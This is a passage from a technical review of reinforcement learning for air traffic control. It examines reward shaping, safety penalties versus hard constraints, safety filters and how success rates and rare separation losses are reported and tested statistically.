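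The proof rests on cancellation. Over an episode of H steps, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards reduces to

$$\gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy cannot influence the starting state s₀, but it can influence the final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the designer therefore has to set the final potential to zero in episodes that end. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) warns that, without this step, a cut-off after a fixed number of steps leaves a bias. If the potential in X-Plus were minus the distance from the centreline in NM, and were not set to zero at the end, an aircraft that finished 10 NM out would lose an extra 0.49 points, discounted to the start of the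 episode. This is twice the value of the 5 points for staying in the sector, discounted in the same way.

If an aircraft moves 5 NM off its route, stays there for ten minutes and returns, the existing centreline penalty for the ten minutes is about 50 points before discounting. A potential-based version with the final potential set to zero would penalise the move out, give a tiny positive reward at each step while the aircraft stayed there, and reward the return. After discounting, these penalties and rewards would sum to zero.

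The existing X-Plus step rewards do not have this form, because they depend on the current situation or the last action rather than on the difference between two potentials. This is intentional for some of them, because ensured separation and a low number of instructions are goals in their own right, and policies that neglect them are meant to score worse.

The aircraft only has to leave at the right level, so the level reward is closer to a hint, but it penalises every step before the policy selects that level. Waiting ten minutes to begin a 20,000-foot descent adds about 99 points of penalty before discounting, even if the aircraft reaches its exit level in time. Using the same curve as a potential would give early and late instructions the same total level reward and leave the timing to the other terms.

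Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 driving papers used shaping, which adds hints to the reward, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. They studied eight of these papers in detail, and none separated the hints from the true objective or offered a guarantee that the hints were safe. They recommend defining the two separately and reporting the total for each.

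The guarantee has limits even when the formula is right. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, the extra rewards have the same effect as starting with better estimates of each action's value, so they can save training time but cannot improve the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the classical result assumes a potential that stays fixed throughout training. It therefore does not cover changes like the one in the avoidance experiment, where the safety weight jumped from 0 to 2 partway through training. That jump resembles Knox and colleagues' suggestion to start with a small collision penalty and raise it gradually to its true value as the policy improves. In both cases, the final weights define the task, and the earlier ones only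 help the policy learn it.

Potential-based rewards don't change which policy is best, so they can't correct a bad objective. If Carvell and colleagues converted every step reward into a potential-based one, only the terminal rewards would define the objective. The best policy could then fly two aircraft through the same point and still earn 35 points. The objective would need its own penalty for losing separation before any conversion.

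## Safety as a weighted penalty or as a hard limit

A penalty for losing separation discourages unsafe behaviour but does not forbid it, because a large enough gain on another term in the weighted sum can outweigh the penalty. A designer who wants a firm limit can instead cap the expected number of separation losses, rank safety above efficiency, block unsafe actions, or simulate each plan before carrying it out.

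### How the weight chooses the policy

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that an agent with a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects other rewards to outweigh the penalty. One of the book's exercises compares two policies, and its numbers can be applied to air traffic. Suppose that over the same long run of traffic, a fast policy earns 90 points for efficiency and has 12 losses of separation, while a cautious one earns 70 points and has 5 losses.

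| Penalty per loss of separation | Fast policy's total | Cautious policy's total | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 65 | Fast |
| 2 | 66 | 60 | Fast |
| 4 | 42 | 50 | Cautious |
| 10 | −30 | 20 | Cautious |

The preferred policy changes at a penalty of 20/7, or about 2.9, because the fast policy gains 20 points for 7 extra losses. If shorter routes raise the fast policy's efficiency score to 150, with the same 12 losses, that threshold rises to 11.4. The fast policy is then preferred again at a penalty of 10, although its safety has not changed. Likewise, the safety weight of 2 in the running example is meaningful only relative to the other weights.

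A very large penalty reduces this problem but makes learning harder. With the penalty of about 110,000 worked out earlier for Osipychev and colleagues' design, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of a violation per episode, violations alone would give episode scores a standard deviation of about 3,500 points. A successful flight earns 100 points, so training would have to average about 1,200 episodes just to reduce this noise to the size of the success reward.

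Li and colleagues state that their system must put safety first, but their objective is an equally weighted sum of efficiency and safety. They first define formal limits on separation and on the sector's lateral boundary, then "soften" them into penalties so that the aircraft can explore more widely during training. Only the limits on aircraft performance and flight levels remain hard constraints.

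### A budget for losses of separation

Constrained reinforcement learning measures safety separately from the reward. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J_R among those whose expected cost J_C is within a budget d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

If the cost is the number of losses of separation and the budget is 8, the fast policy fails whether it earns 90 points or 150. The usual way to train such a policy is to turn the limit back into a penalty, but with a weight that adjusts itself. The combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

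$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier λ acts as a price for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy has room to spare.

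Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and training can choose only between the original two policies. The fast policy scores higher for the first eight rounds and breaks the budget each time, so λ rises in steps of 0.4 to 3.2. The cautious policy then scores higher, and λ falls in steps of 0.3 until the fast policy scores higher again. After that, training keeps switching between the two. Real policies change more gradually, but the same lag lets them break the limit during training and can make them swing between too risky and too cautious. Bista describes a remedy by Stooke and others (2020), which also adjusts λ according to the current size of the violation and how quickly it is changing.

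PPO-Lagrangian applies this method to PPO. In the version in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), which concerns planning missions rather than separating aircraft, each policy update weights reward by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by the remainder, so at λ = 9 avoiding cost makes up 90% of the objective. An alternative, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), restricts each update to a small change whose estimated cost meets the budget. If no such change exists, CPO uses the update only to reduce cost. CPO stays closer to the limit during training, but it is more complex and can still exceed the limit because it relies on approximations.

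A policy that meets the limit on average can still be unsafe on a particular day. In the two-policy example, the best mixture earns 78.6 points and averages exactly 8 losses, but three-sevenths of the time it uses the fast policy, which breaks the limit. A limit of one loss per 100 episodes would also allow one collision per 100 episodes, if every loss counts equally.

Discounting can loosen the limit further. The standard formulation discounts costs the same way as rewards, so a loss of separation at the end of an X-Plus episode would count as only 0.05. A budget of 0.01 would then permit such a loss in one of every five episodes. The mission-planning study avoids this by adjusting λ according to the rate of violations.

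Separation rules apply at every moment, not on average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier suits a limit on the total cost of a run but is fundamentally unsuited to limits that must hold in every state. One response is to let the multiplier depend on the state. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) uses one such method, Feasible Actor Critic, as one of its baselines.

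Strict limits also provide little data for adjusting the multiplier. If the limit were one loss of separation per 100,000 hours of sector time, a policy exactly at the limit would average half a loss in 50,000 hours, about as long as the avoidance policy in X-Plus trained with its safety reward. Almost every training round would contain no losses. Designers would probably have to limit something more frequent, such as breaches of ensured separation, and then show that this keeps actual losses rare enough.

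*A Deep Ensemble Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Air Traffic Control* (2020) recommended constrained learning for systems that change headings and altitudes, because the rules governing those actions are complex. However, the 2026 designs by Carvell and colleagues, Aziz and Wei, and Sharifi and colleagues still use weighted penalties.

### Ranking safety above efficiency

Ranked objectives remove the need to set a weight between safety and efficiency. The designer compares policies on safety first and considers efficiency only among those that are equally safe, so no gain in efficiency can make up for a loss of safety.

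But a third policy with 4.9 losses that left most aircraft circling would beat the cautious policy too. A budget avoids this, because once a policy is within the limit, further safety gains no longer take priority over everything else. Exact ties are also rare in simulation, and a difference between 5 and 6 losses may be due to chance. Designers therefore have to decide how close two results must be to count as equal, which requires some of the judgement that the ranking was meant to remove.

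The order can be contentious as well, as with the choice between a slight loss of separation and an excursion.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A mask gives forbidden actions a probability of zero and divides the probability among the others. Li and colleagues apply a mask to their 27 combinations of heading, speed and level changes. It excludes actions that the aircraft cannot perform or that break fixed procedures, but by design it does not account for other traffic. The mask therefore allows actions that lead straight to a loss of separation, and only the penalties discourage them.

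A filter checks the action that the policy has chosen and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest one that passes. Many filters use a barrier function, a number that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For two aeroplanes, *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* (2025) uses

$$h = d^2 - D^2$$

where d is the distance between them and D is the minimum allowed. When decisions come at fixed intervals, a common test is

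$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\beta)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

An action passes if it uses up no more than a fraction β of the current safety margin h. If h starts positive and every action taken passes, h never becomes negative.

This barrier can leave the filter with no permitted action. Suppose two aircraft in X-Plus fly head-on at 480 knots each, with D = 5 NM and β = 0.2, so the filter blocks any action that would use more than 20% of the remaining margin in one step. The aircraft close by 1.6 NM per step. At 17.6 NM, carrying on uses 19% of the margin, so the filter does not intervene. One step later, at 16 NM, carrying on would use 21%. Turning either aircraft by 10 degrees barely changes how fast they close, so the filter blocks all five actions, 41 seconds before the aircraft would lose separation and with no earlier warning. A better barrier would account for how quickly the aircraft are closing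 and how long they need to turn.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a barrier that includes closing speed. They used PPO to train delivery drones to stay apart by choosing once a second whether to slow down, hold speed or speed up. They then added the barrier as a filter on the drones' actions, without retraining. If no action satisfied the barrier, the filter selected the one that violated it least. They ran each setting for 100 episodes, each with about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes and with errors in the drones' reported positions and speeds.

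The filter made no measurable difference to near mid-air collisions, which the study defines as passes within 100 metres. At least one action nearly always met the filter's safety test, so a lack of safe options does not explain this result. In its most cautious setting, when the errors were small, the filter overrode almost every decision, but the drones were no safer. When Zongo and Wei corrected the policy's inputs for possible errors instead of filtering its actions, near mid-air collisions fell from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per episode.

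The paper explains that the filter looks only one second ahead, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds, so replacing one action can spoil the sequence. It also notes that the barrier was designed by hand and that three possible actions allow only coarse corrections. Giving closing speed more weight, so that the filter intervened earlier, worsened the results, and at the highest weight the filtered policy did worse than the unfiltered one.

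Zongo and Wei suggest that regulators may still want an action filter, because engineers can prove that it keeps aircraft in the safe region whatever the policy does. But that guarantee does not seem to have held in their own simulation. The barrier used the same 100-metre limit that defines a near collision, so it should have prevented nearly all of them. It probably failed because the filter predicts the effect of one drone's speed change without accounting for neighbours that are changing speed too.

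Filters that look further ahead may help. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) applied several filters to deliberately unsafe policies for road vehicles, and only the filters that relied on a backup manoeuvre avoided every collision. An aeroplane cannot stop as a car can, however, so its backup manoeuvre needs free airspace.

### Conflicting limits with three aircraft

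In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) built a filter that looks ahead. Before any flight, they calculate whether two aircraft in a given position can still avoid each other if both cooperate. The filter uses that calculation as its barrier, so it accounts for limits on turning and braking.

The calculation covers only two aircraft. With three, an aircraft may be able to avoid either of the others but not both, which researchers call a "leaky corner". Working out every combination in advance would take far too much computation, so each aircraft's filter deals only with its most urgent neighbour. Choi and colleagues add a term to the reward that penalises an aircraft for approaching others when two or more are already nearby, so that it learns to stay out of places where the hard limit might fail.

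The tests used simulated air taxis around San Francisco Bay, with 8 aircraft merging into one corridor and 16 in two crossing corridors. The air taxis cannot fly slower than 60 knots. The table shows averages over 25 episodes for three ways of training. The near-collision columns give the share of recorded moments when aircraft were closer than the study's safety distance of 1,500 feet.

| Training | Merging: travel time (s) | Merging: near collisions | Crossing: travel time (s) | Crossing: near collisions |
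|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or crowding penalty | 676 | 0.055% | 987 | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 618 | 0.042% | 781 | 0.129% |
| Filter and crowding penalty | 451 | 0.021% | 661 | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both layouts. It also more than halved near collisions in the merging traffic, but the crossing traffic was hardly any safer than with the first policy. Training with the filter alone more than doubled near collisions in the crossing traffic, and no version eliminated near collisions.

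The filter did better with small quadcopters, which can stop in mid-air. In simulations with eight of them, the full method had no near collisions, while two rival methods each had them in about 9% of recorded moments. In a flight test with three real drones, a policy trained with the filter finished a course in 13 seconds. A policy trained without the filter but flown with it took 25 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint and the drone had to go round again.

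A filter also complicates learning. If the policy chooses a left turn and the filter changes it to a right turn, the result reflects only the right turn. Bista therefore recommends training the function that estimates returns on the action the aircraft carried out. Action stacking would add another complication, because a filter that approved seven 10-degree turns separately might not approve a single 70-degree turn.

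### Simulating the whole plan: Agent Mallard

A one-step check can miss a conflict that is several minutes away. Agent Mallard, also from Project Bluebird, simulates the next hour of traffic before it commits to a plan. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rules-based system, so it doesn't use reinforcement learning.

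Mallard is intended for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 NM to either side, so the two lanes are 7 NM apart. Aircraft in different lanes stay at least 5 NM apart if each keeps within 1 NM of its lane's centre. This layout reduces the choice of heading to a choice between a few lanes.

Every few seconds, Mallard goes through the following steps:

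1. It gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic.
2. It simulates all the plans together in BluebirdDT under normal conditions, with different winds, and with pilots who respond late. It also checks what would happen if the aircraft received no instructions for 15 minutes.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's climbs or descents, relative headings and relative speeds.
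4. It tries a ranked list of remedies for that type of conflict. The general list starts with moving both aircraft to parallel lanes, followed by a descent, a climb, an exchange of levels and matching speeds.
5. It simulates the whole sector again after each change. If another conflict appears, it tries to resolve that too, up to three changes deep, and backtracks if it gets stuck.
6. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft and issues each instruction when the aircraft reach the right positions.

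The 15-minute test makes ensured separation a pass-or-fail rule. In X-Plus, a policy is penalised for relying on a later instruction, but large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Mallard rejects any plan that relies on a later instruction, however efficient it is.

If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. This fallback gives up the agreed exit levels and fuel economy to keep the aircraft separated, so in effect it ranks separation above both. Kent and colleagues count each use of the fallback as a failure in their tests.

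This approach can require a lot of computation. With six remedies for each conflict and three levels of search, Mallard might have to simulate 259 versions of the sector's plan, each under several conditions. Most searches should end much sooner, and Kent and colleagues propose testing several remedies in parallel.

The check also depends on how accurate the simulator is and which conditions it covers. A plan that fails in 1% of possible winds would pass all 100 random wind tests about 37% of the time. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the simulator would carry over into Mallard's decisions, that its pair-by-pair method may fail in dense clusters of aircraft, and that severe weather could make the fixed routes unusable.

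In early tests on a few training scenarios, Mallard found and resolved conflicts without creating new ones, and controllers who reviewed its logic gave encouraging feedback. Kent and colleagues do not report how often aircraft lost separation or how often the fallback was used, and they leave a full evaluation to future work.

### The case for weighted penalties

Weighted penalties are much simpler than hard limits. A designer can add one to the reward and train with ordinary PPO, without a second function to estimate costs or a multiplier to tune. The objective also stays the same while the policy learns, whereas a changing multiplier keeps altering it. Choi and colleagues note that training with PPO-Lagrangian is often unstable, partly because the multipliers are inaccurate.

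Penalties also let the policy make mistakes in simulation, where they do no harm. Li and colleagues gave this reason for softening their limits. Even Choi and colleagues switch their filter off for the first half of training and then gradually increase the separation distance, because a strict filter from the start would hinder exploration and make the policy too cautious.

When every available action would break the separation minimum, a graded penalty still ranks a wider pass above a closer one. A hard limit rejects them all, so another rule is needed to choose among them. Zongo and Wei's rule picks the smallest violation, which is effectively a penalty applied only when no action meets the limit.

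The two approaches can therefore be combined, with penalties used to train the policy and a hard check applied to its instructions in use. The X-Plus policies and Mallard already share a simulator, so an obvious test would be to simulate each stacked instruction for 15 minutes without further commands and reject it if the aircraft lost separation. The number of rejections would show how often policies trained with the weighted reward chose a plan that a hard limit would rule out. Neither Carvell and colleagues nor Kent and colleagues report such a test.

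## What a success rate hides

The success rate is the share of episodes that meet every criterion a study chooses. X-Plus uses the three terminal criteria: the right exit, no excursion and fewer than 30 actions per aircraft.

Suppose two policies each pass 90 of 100 episodes. The first fails the other ten because it sends an aircraft into a neighbouring sector. The second keeps every aircraft in its sector but fails ten episodes because it gives an aircraft a thirtieth small turn. Both have a success rate of 90%, although only the first policy's failures are dangerous.

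Separate pass rates show this difference but not whether failures occur in the same episodes. If a policy passes each of the three criteria in 90% of episodes, its success rate is 90% when the same episodes fail all three, about 73% when the failures are independent, and 70% when no episode fails more than one. Failing all three in the same episodes suggests a single cause, such as one awkward pair of routes.

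Success rates also count different things. Brittain and Wei's 99.97% is a share of conflicts, while Sharifi and colleagues count delivery drones that finish their missions. With two different drone types, 97.75% of drones finished when both fleets used learned policies, or an average of 19.55 out of 20 per episode. If drones failed in pairs, as in a near mid-air collision, the published average and spread imply that roughly one episode in five included a failure, which would make the success rate per episode about 80%. The learned policies completed 5.5% more missions than the hand-written rules and had 71% fewer near collisions. Nearly all missions succeeded under the rules too, so the success rate could not rise much.

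### Late success with 37 actions

In the route-following experiment, the 37-action policy was slow to succeed reliably, even though its reward levelled off at about the same value as the five-action policy's. Carvell and colleagues traced this to the policy taking too many actions, which is unexpected because it can make a 70-degree turn with one action instead of seven. They found the cause only by looking at each criterion separately. The success curve alone might suggest that the policy had trouble guiding aircraft to their exits.

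Such a fault could easily fail to show in the reward curve. A policy that fails only the action criterion loses 25 points at the end of the episode, before discounting. It loses about 32 if one aircraft flies 2 NM off its centreline for the whole episode. A policy that gave too many instructions but followed the routes slightly more closely could therefore earn the same total as one that passed every criterion. Logging each criterion separately takes almost no extra computing, and in this case it changed the diagnosis from poor navigation to too many instructions.

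### Separation in the avoidance test

None of the three criteria concerns separation, so the success rate does not measure whether a policy keeps aircraft apart. To measure this for the avoidance policies, Carvell's team ran each trained policy for 100 episodes with two aircraft, recorded the smallest distance between the aircraft in each, and counted a loss of separation whenever that distance was below 5 NM.

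| Result over 100 episodes | Five actions, stacked | 37 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a loss of separation | 1 | 9 |
| Mean actions per episode | 81.2 | 126.3 |
| Standard deviation of actions | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| Average time between actions | 22 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Largest share of episodes that could have met the action limit | 24% | 3% |

The last two rows are calculations from the published figures. Two aircraft can receive at most 58 actions within the limit. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, gives the largest possible share of episodes with 58 or fewer actions. If the counts follow a bell curve, the share is only about 4% for the stacked policy and practically zero for the other.

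Carvell and colleagues do not give a success rate for these policies, but both would apparently score close to zero on the three criteria. Without the action criterion, both might score close to 100%. Either way, the success rate would not show that one policy lost separation nine times as often as the other.

The number of actions is itself a problem. If each instruction and readback takes 5.8 seconds, the stacked policy would occupy the radio 26% of the time with only two aircraft, and the 37-action policy would occupy it 41% of the time. The seven-instruction episode mentioned earlier is more than five standard deviations below the stacked policy's average number of instructions.

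The test also has no baseline. The aircraft start on randomly chosen routes, and many pairs might never come within 5 NM of each other even without avoidance maneuvers. If only 20 of the 100 episodes contained a real conflict, one loss of separation would be a failure rate of 5% per conflict, and nine would be 45%. The researchers first trained the avoidance policy without any safety reward, and could have used that version as a baseline. Running it on the same scenarios would have shown how many losses the later training prevented.

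The success count also doesn't measure whether separation was ensured. An episode counts as a success if the aircraft stay at least 5 NM apart, even if they were on a collision course until a last-minute turn. A policy that intervenes every 22 seconds may well depend on its next instruction to keep them apart. The simulator already calculates the projected distance for the reward, so the researchers could also have reported how long each pair spent on courses that would bring them within 5 NM of each other.

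### The statistics of rare failures

One loss in 100 episodes is an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4% (the exact 95% confidence interval). For nine losses in 100, the interval is 4.2% to 16.4%.

These intervals overlap slightly, but a direct comparison still favours the stacked policy. If the two policies were equally safe, chance would divide ten losses at least as unevenly as one and nine about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The size of the advantage is much less certain. By a standard approximation, the 37-action policy's true rate of losses could be anywhere from 1.2 to 70 times the stacked policy's.

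A result of zero losses would not have proved safety either. If the true probability of a loss is p, the chance of 100 clean episodes in a row is (1 − p) to the power of 100. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

A shortcut for this calculation, the "rule of three", puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

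Software may report an upper limit of 3.6% for the same 100 failure-free episodes. As GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains, a standard 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. With no failures, there is nothing to leave out at the lower end, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence. Researchers should state whether the limit they report has 95% or 97.5% confidence.

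An upper limit is also a poor estimate of risk. If a test looks for ten kinds of failure and finds none in 100 episodes, the upper limit for each kind is about 3%. Adding the ten limits gives a total risk of 30%, although the same episodes limit the combined rate to about 3%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such conservative figures can backfire in later calculations. They recommend a Bayesian estimate that starts from what people already know about the risk. Assuming no prior knowledge doesn't give a single estimate, because there are several ways to express ignorance. After 100 episodes without a failure, two common choices give average estimates of 1.0% and 0.5%.

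Larger tests would take little computing time in X-Plus. The avoidance training took around 60 hours for just over 30 million steps, or about 500,000 steps an hour. At that speed, the 100 test episodes would take less than four minutes. Showing that losses occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes would take about 3,000 episodes without a loss, or under two hours. If one episode had a loss, the total needed would rise to about 4,700.

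Showing that the policy meets even the much stricter limit of one loss per 100,000 hours of sector time would take only about 15 days on one server, provided no losses occurred. These estimates are rough, since stacking requires extra queries while testing skips the learning updates. The tests would also cover only the simulated scenarios, so they would not show how the policy handles wind or other traffic.

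### Repeated training

More test episodes cannot show whether another training run would produce an equally good policy. Training starts from random network weights and involves random exploration, so the same reward and settings can produce policies of quite different quality. Carvell and colleagues report one avoidance policy for each set of actions and no repeated runs. Fisher's test therefore compares two particular networks, but the researchers draw a conclusion about small and large action sets in general.

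If the size of the action set made no difference, the small set would still come out ahead half the time in a comparison of single runs. With five runs of each, the chance that all five small-set policies would beat all five large-set policies is only 1 in 252. At 60 hours a run, those ten runs would take 25 days on one server, or five days on five servers.

The route-following comparison has the same weakness, since the paper does not mention repeating that training either. The explanation that small action sets are easier to learn is plausible and fits the avoidance result, but one run of each is weak evidence for a general rule.

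Other researchers can now repeat the test because Project Bluebird's *Bluebird Gymnasium*, a public software package built on the same simulator, includes the X-Plus sector. They would need to match the paper's rewards and scenarios, then train several policies with each action set.

### Diffusion-AC's 94.1%

Li and colleagues ran a larger test of Diffusion-AC, the system that controls one aircraft among many, with 1,000 episodes at each traffic density. They reported the main kinds of failure separately. Their headline success rate is 94.1% in dense traffic, with 48 other aircraft.

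In this test, a flight succeeds if it reaches its assigned point without a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 200 metres of another aircraft at the same level. A flight can pass 1 km from another aircraft and still count as a success, although the separation minimum is 10 km. In light traffic, Diffusion-AC and three of the four methods compared with it succeeded in every episode but lost separation in 2 to 9 episodes per 1,000, so all of those losses happened in flights counted as successes. The study uses a stricter definition during training, when an episode with any loss of separation does not count towards moving to denser traffic.

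The table shows the results in dense traffic for Diffusion-AC, PPO, and Safe-DQN-X, a method with a separate network for safety.

| Episodes out of 1,000 | Diffusion-AC | PPO | Safe-DQN-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the assigned point | 941 | 933 | 912 |
| Ended in a near mid-air collision | 12 | 64 | 30 |
| Ran out of time | 47 | 3 | 58 |
| Included a loss of separation | 28 | 107 | 72 |
| Reached the point without a loss of separation | 925–941 | 890–893 | 870–912 |

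The success rates of Diffusion-AC and PPO differ by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But almost all of PPO's failures were near collisions, while most of Diffusion-AC's were from running out of time. PPO also had a higher success rate than Safe-DQN-X, even though PPO had more than twice as many near collisions.

The last row is calculated from the others. PPO lost separation in 107 episodes, and at most 67 of these ended in a near collision or ran out of time, so at least 40 of its successes included a loss of separation. For Diffusion-AC, the number is between 0 and 16. If we count only flights that kept the required separation, Diffusion-AC's lead widens to between 3 and 5 points.

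According to the paper's abstract, Diffusion-AC had about 59% fewer near collisions than the next-best method. The closest match among the compared methods is Safe-DQN-X, whose near-collision rate was 3.0% against 1.2% for Diffusion-AC, a reduction of 60%. The 59% figure matches a different experiment, in which removing the gradual training programme from Diffusion-AC raised its rate to 2.9%. Compared with PPO, which had the next-best success rate, the reduction is 81%. Diffusion-AC is safer in this simulator whichever comparison is used, but the size of the reduction depends on the baseline, which needs to be clearly named.

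Li and colleagues mention repeated training only in their tests of different settings, which used five runs each. With Diffusion-AC's standard settings, the average success rates were 94.10% to 94.15%, so its headline result was probably not a lucky run. They report no such check for the other methods.

Those tests also show that choosing settings by success rate alone can increase danger. One setting controls how strongly training favours the actions with the highest estimated value. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased success from 94.10% to 94.28% but also increased near collisions from 1.20% to 1.57%. The researchers sensibly kept it at 1.

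### Missing excursions and implausible flight times

For each method in the table, successes, near collisions and timeouts add up to 100%. That leaves no episodes that ended because the aircraft left the airspace, even though the listed settings treat leaving it as a failure that stops the simulation. It seems unlikely that TD3 never crossed the boundary, since it learned so poorly that it reached its goal in only 4.3% of dense-traffic episodes.

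The researchers may have counted aircraft leaving the sector as timeouts, since both carry the same penalty, or the simulator may have kept aircraft inside the sector. In the first case, some of Diffusion-AC's 47 timeouts could be aircraft that flew into the next sector.

The flight times are also implausible. Successful Diffusion-AC flights averaged 302 steps in dense traffic and 258 even in light traffic. At the stated 30 seconds per step, 302 steps take two and a half hours, but an aircraft flying at 800 km/h can cross the whole airspace in half an hour. Either the successful flights took long detours or each step represents much less than 30 seconds.

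The length of a simulator's time step also affects how many near collisions it counts. Two aircraft crossing at right angles at 800 km/h move 9.4 km relative to each other during a 30-second step. If the simulator measures their distance only once per step, it will detect only about one in thirty passes within 200 metres.

Near collisions make up a surprisingly large share of the reported losses of separation. If the closest distances were spread evenly between 0 and 10 km, only 2% would be under 200 metres. Diffusion-AC's 12 near collisions are equivalent to 43% of its episodes with a loss of separation, and PPO's 64 are equivalent to 60%. The distribution of closest distances would help explain this. The absolute rates are harder to trust, but the comparison between methods is still useful because they all used the same simulator.

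### Ranking policies by total reward

Total reward can hide even more than a success rate, because a gain in one term can cancel a failure in another. In Li and colleagues' training, PPO had the highest reward, about −80 per episode compared with −110 for Diffusion-AC, but it had five times as many near collisions as Diffusion-AC in the dense-traffic test.

The test rewards help explain how this can happen. Diffusion-AC averaged −95.8 for progress towards its goal and −1.98 for safety, so safety made up only 2% of the total. PPO's safety score was −2.14, just 8% worse. Under the paper's listed settings, the progress score cannot fall below −1.5, so the simulator must have applied another large penalty, presumably the one for distance from the goal in the paper's formulas. If so, the total reward mainly measured how far the aircraft was from its goal and for how long.

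Benchmarks can have the same problem. Groot, Leto and colleagues present seven standard air traffic tasks in *BlueSky-Gym* so that researchers can compare learning methods in the same environments. The tasks include descending to a runway, merging with other traffic and leaving a crowded sector. In a first experiment, the team trained four methods for 2 million steps on each task and compared them by total reward. PPO often trailed the others, but no method was best on every task.

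They reasonably used reward to check that the tasks could support stable training, but they advise against making it the main performance measure in later comparisons, because that would stop researchers from experimenting with the reward itself. For example, the fast policy in the earlier comparison scored 78 with a penalty of 1 per loss of separation and −30 with a penalty of 10, for the same behaviour.

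Groot and colleagues suggest measures that do not depend on the reward, such as the number of losses of separation, the average deviation from the best track and the time to reach a waypoint. These measures may favour different policies, but they make the choice between safety and efficiency visible.

### Reporting severity and uncertainty

A simple count of violations records a 4.9 NM pass and a 0.2 NM pass as the same failure. Aloor and Balakrishnan report severity separately from success, which in their corridor tests means reaching the goal within 150 seconds. For each violation of their 300-metre minimum, they record the shortfall, which is 10 metres for aircraft 290 metres apart. They average this over violations only, which can make a worse policy look better. Ten violations with shortfalls of 100 metres average 100 metres, but adding 90 violations with shortfalls of 10 metres lowers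 the average to 19 metres. The average therefore needs to appear beside the number of violations and the worst case.

Duration is another useful measure of severity, and it is part of the reason why Aziz and Wei prefer their shallower network.

Project Bluebird already measures several of these separately. The simulator metrics in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) include losses of separation, assured safety, compliance with agreements between sectors, and the number of clearances.

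The table below uses invented results to show what a fuller report for X-Plus could contain. Each policy has five training runs with 200 test episodes per run, 1,000 in all. Brackets show 95% intervals for the true rate.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three criteria | 900 (88.0–91.8%) | 900 (88.0–91.8%) |
| Wrong exit point or level | 20 (1.2–3.1%) | 2 (0.02–0.7%) |
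| Excursion | 85 (6.8–10.4%) | 4 (0.1–1.0%) |
| 30 or more actions for an aircraft | 10 (0.5–1.8%) | 96 (7.8–11.6%) |
| Failed exactly two criteria (none failed three) | 15 | 2 |
| Loss of separation | 3 (0.06–0.9%) | 12 (0.6–2.1%) |
| Loss of separation despite passing all three criteria | 1 | 9 |
| Closest pass | 4.2 NM | 0.9 NM |
| Furthest distance outside the sector | 6.0 NM | 0.4 NM |
| Highest action count for one aircraft | 33 | 36 |
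| Losses of separation in each training run | 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 5 |

The intervals treat all 1,000 episodes as independent tests of the same policy, which is reasonable here because the training runs differ about as much as they would by chance. If ten of Policy B's 12 losses had come from one run, its interval would be too narrow, and the researchers would need to find out what went wrong in that run.

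Both policies have a success rate of 90%, but they need different fixes. Policy A mostly has to learn to stay inside the sector. Policy B fails almost entirely by exceeding the action limit, so raising the limit to 40 would lift its success rate to 99.4%. Policy B would still lose separation in 12 episodes, once with the aircraft less than a mile apart.

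## Tests under conditions absent from training

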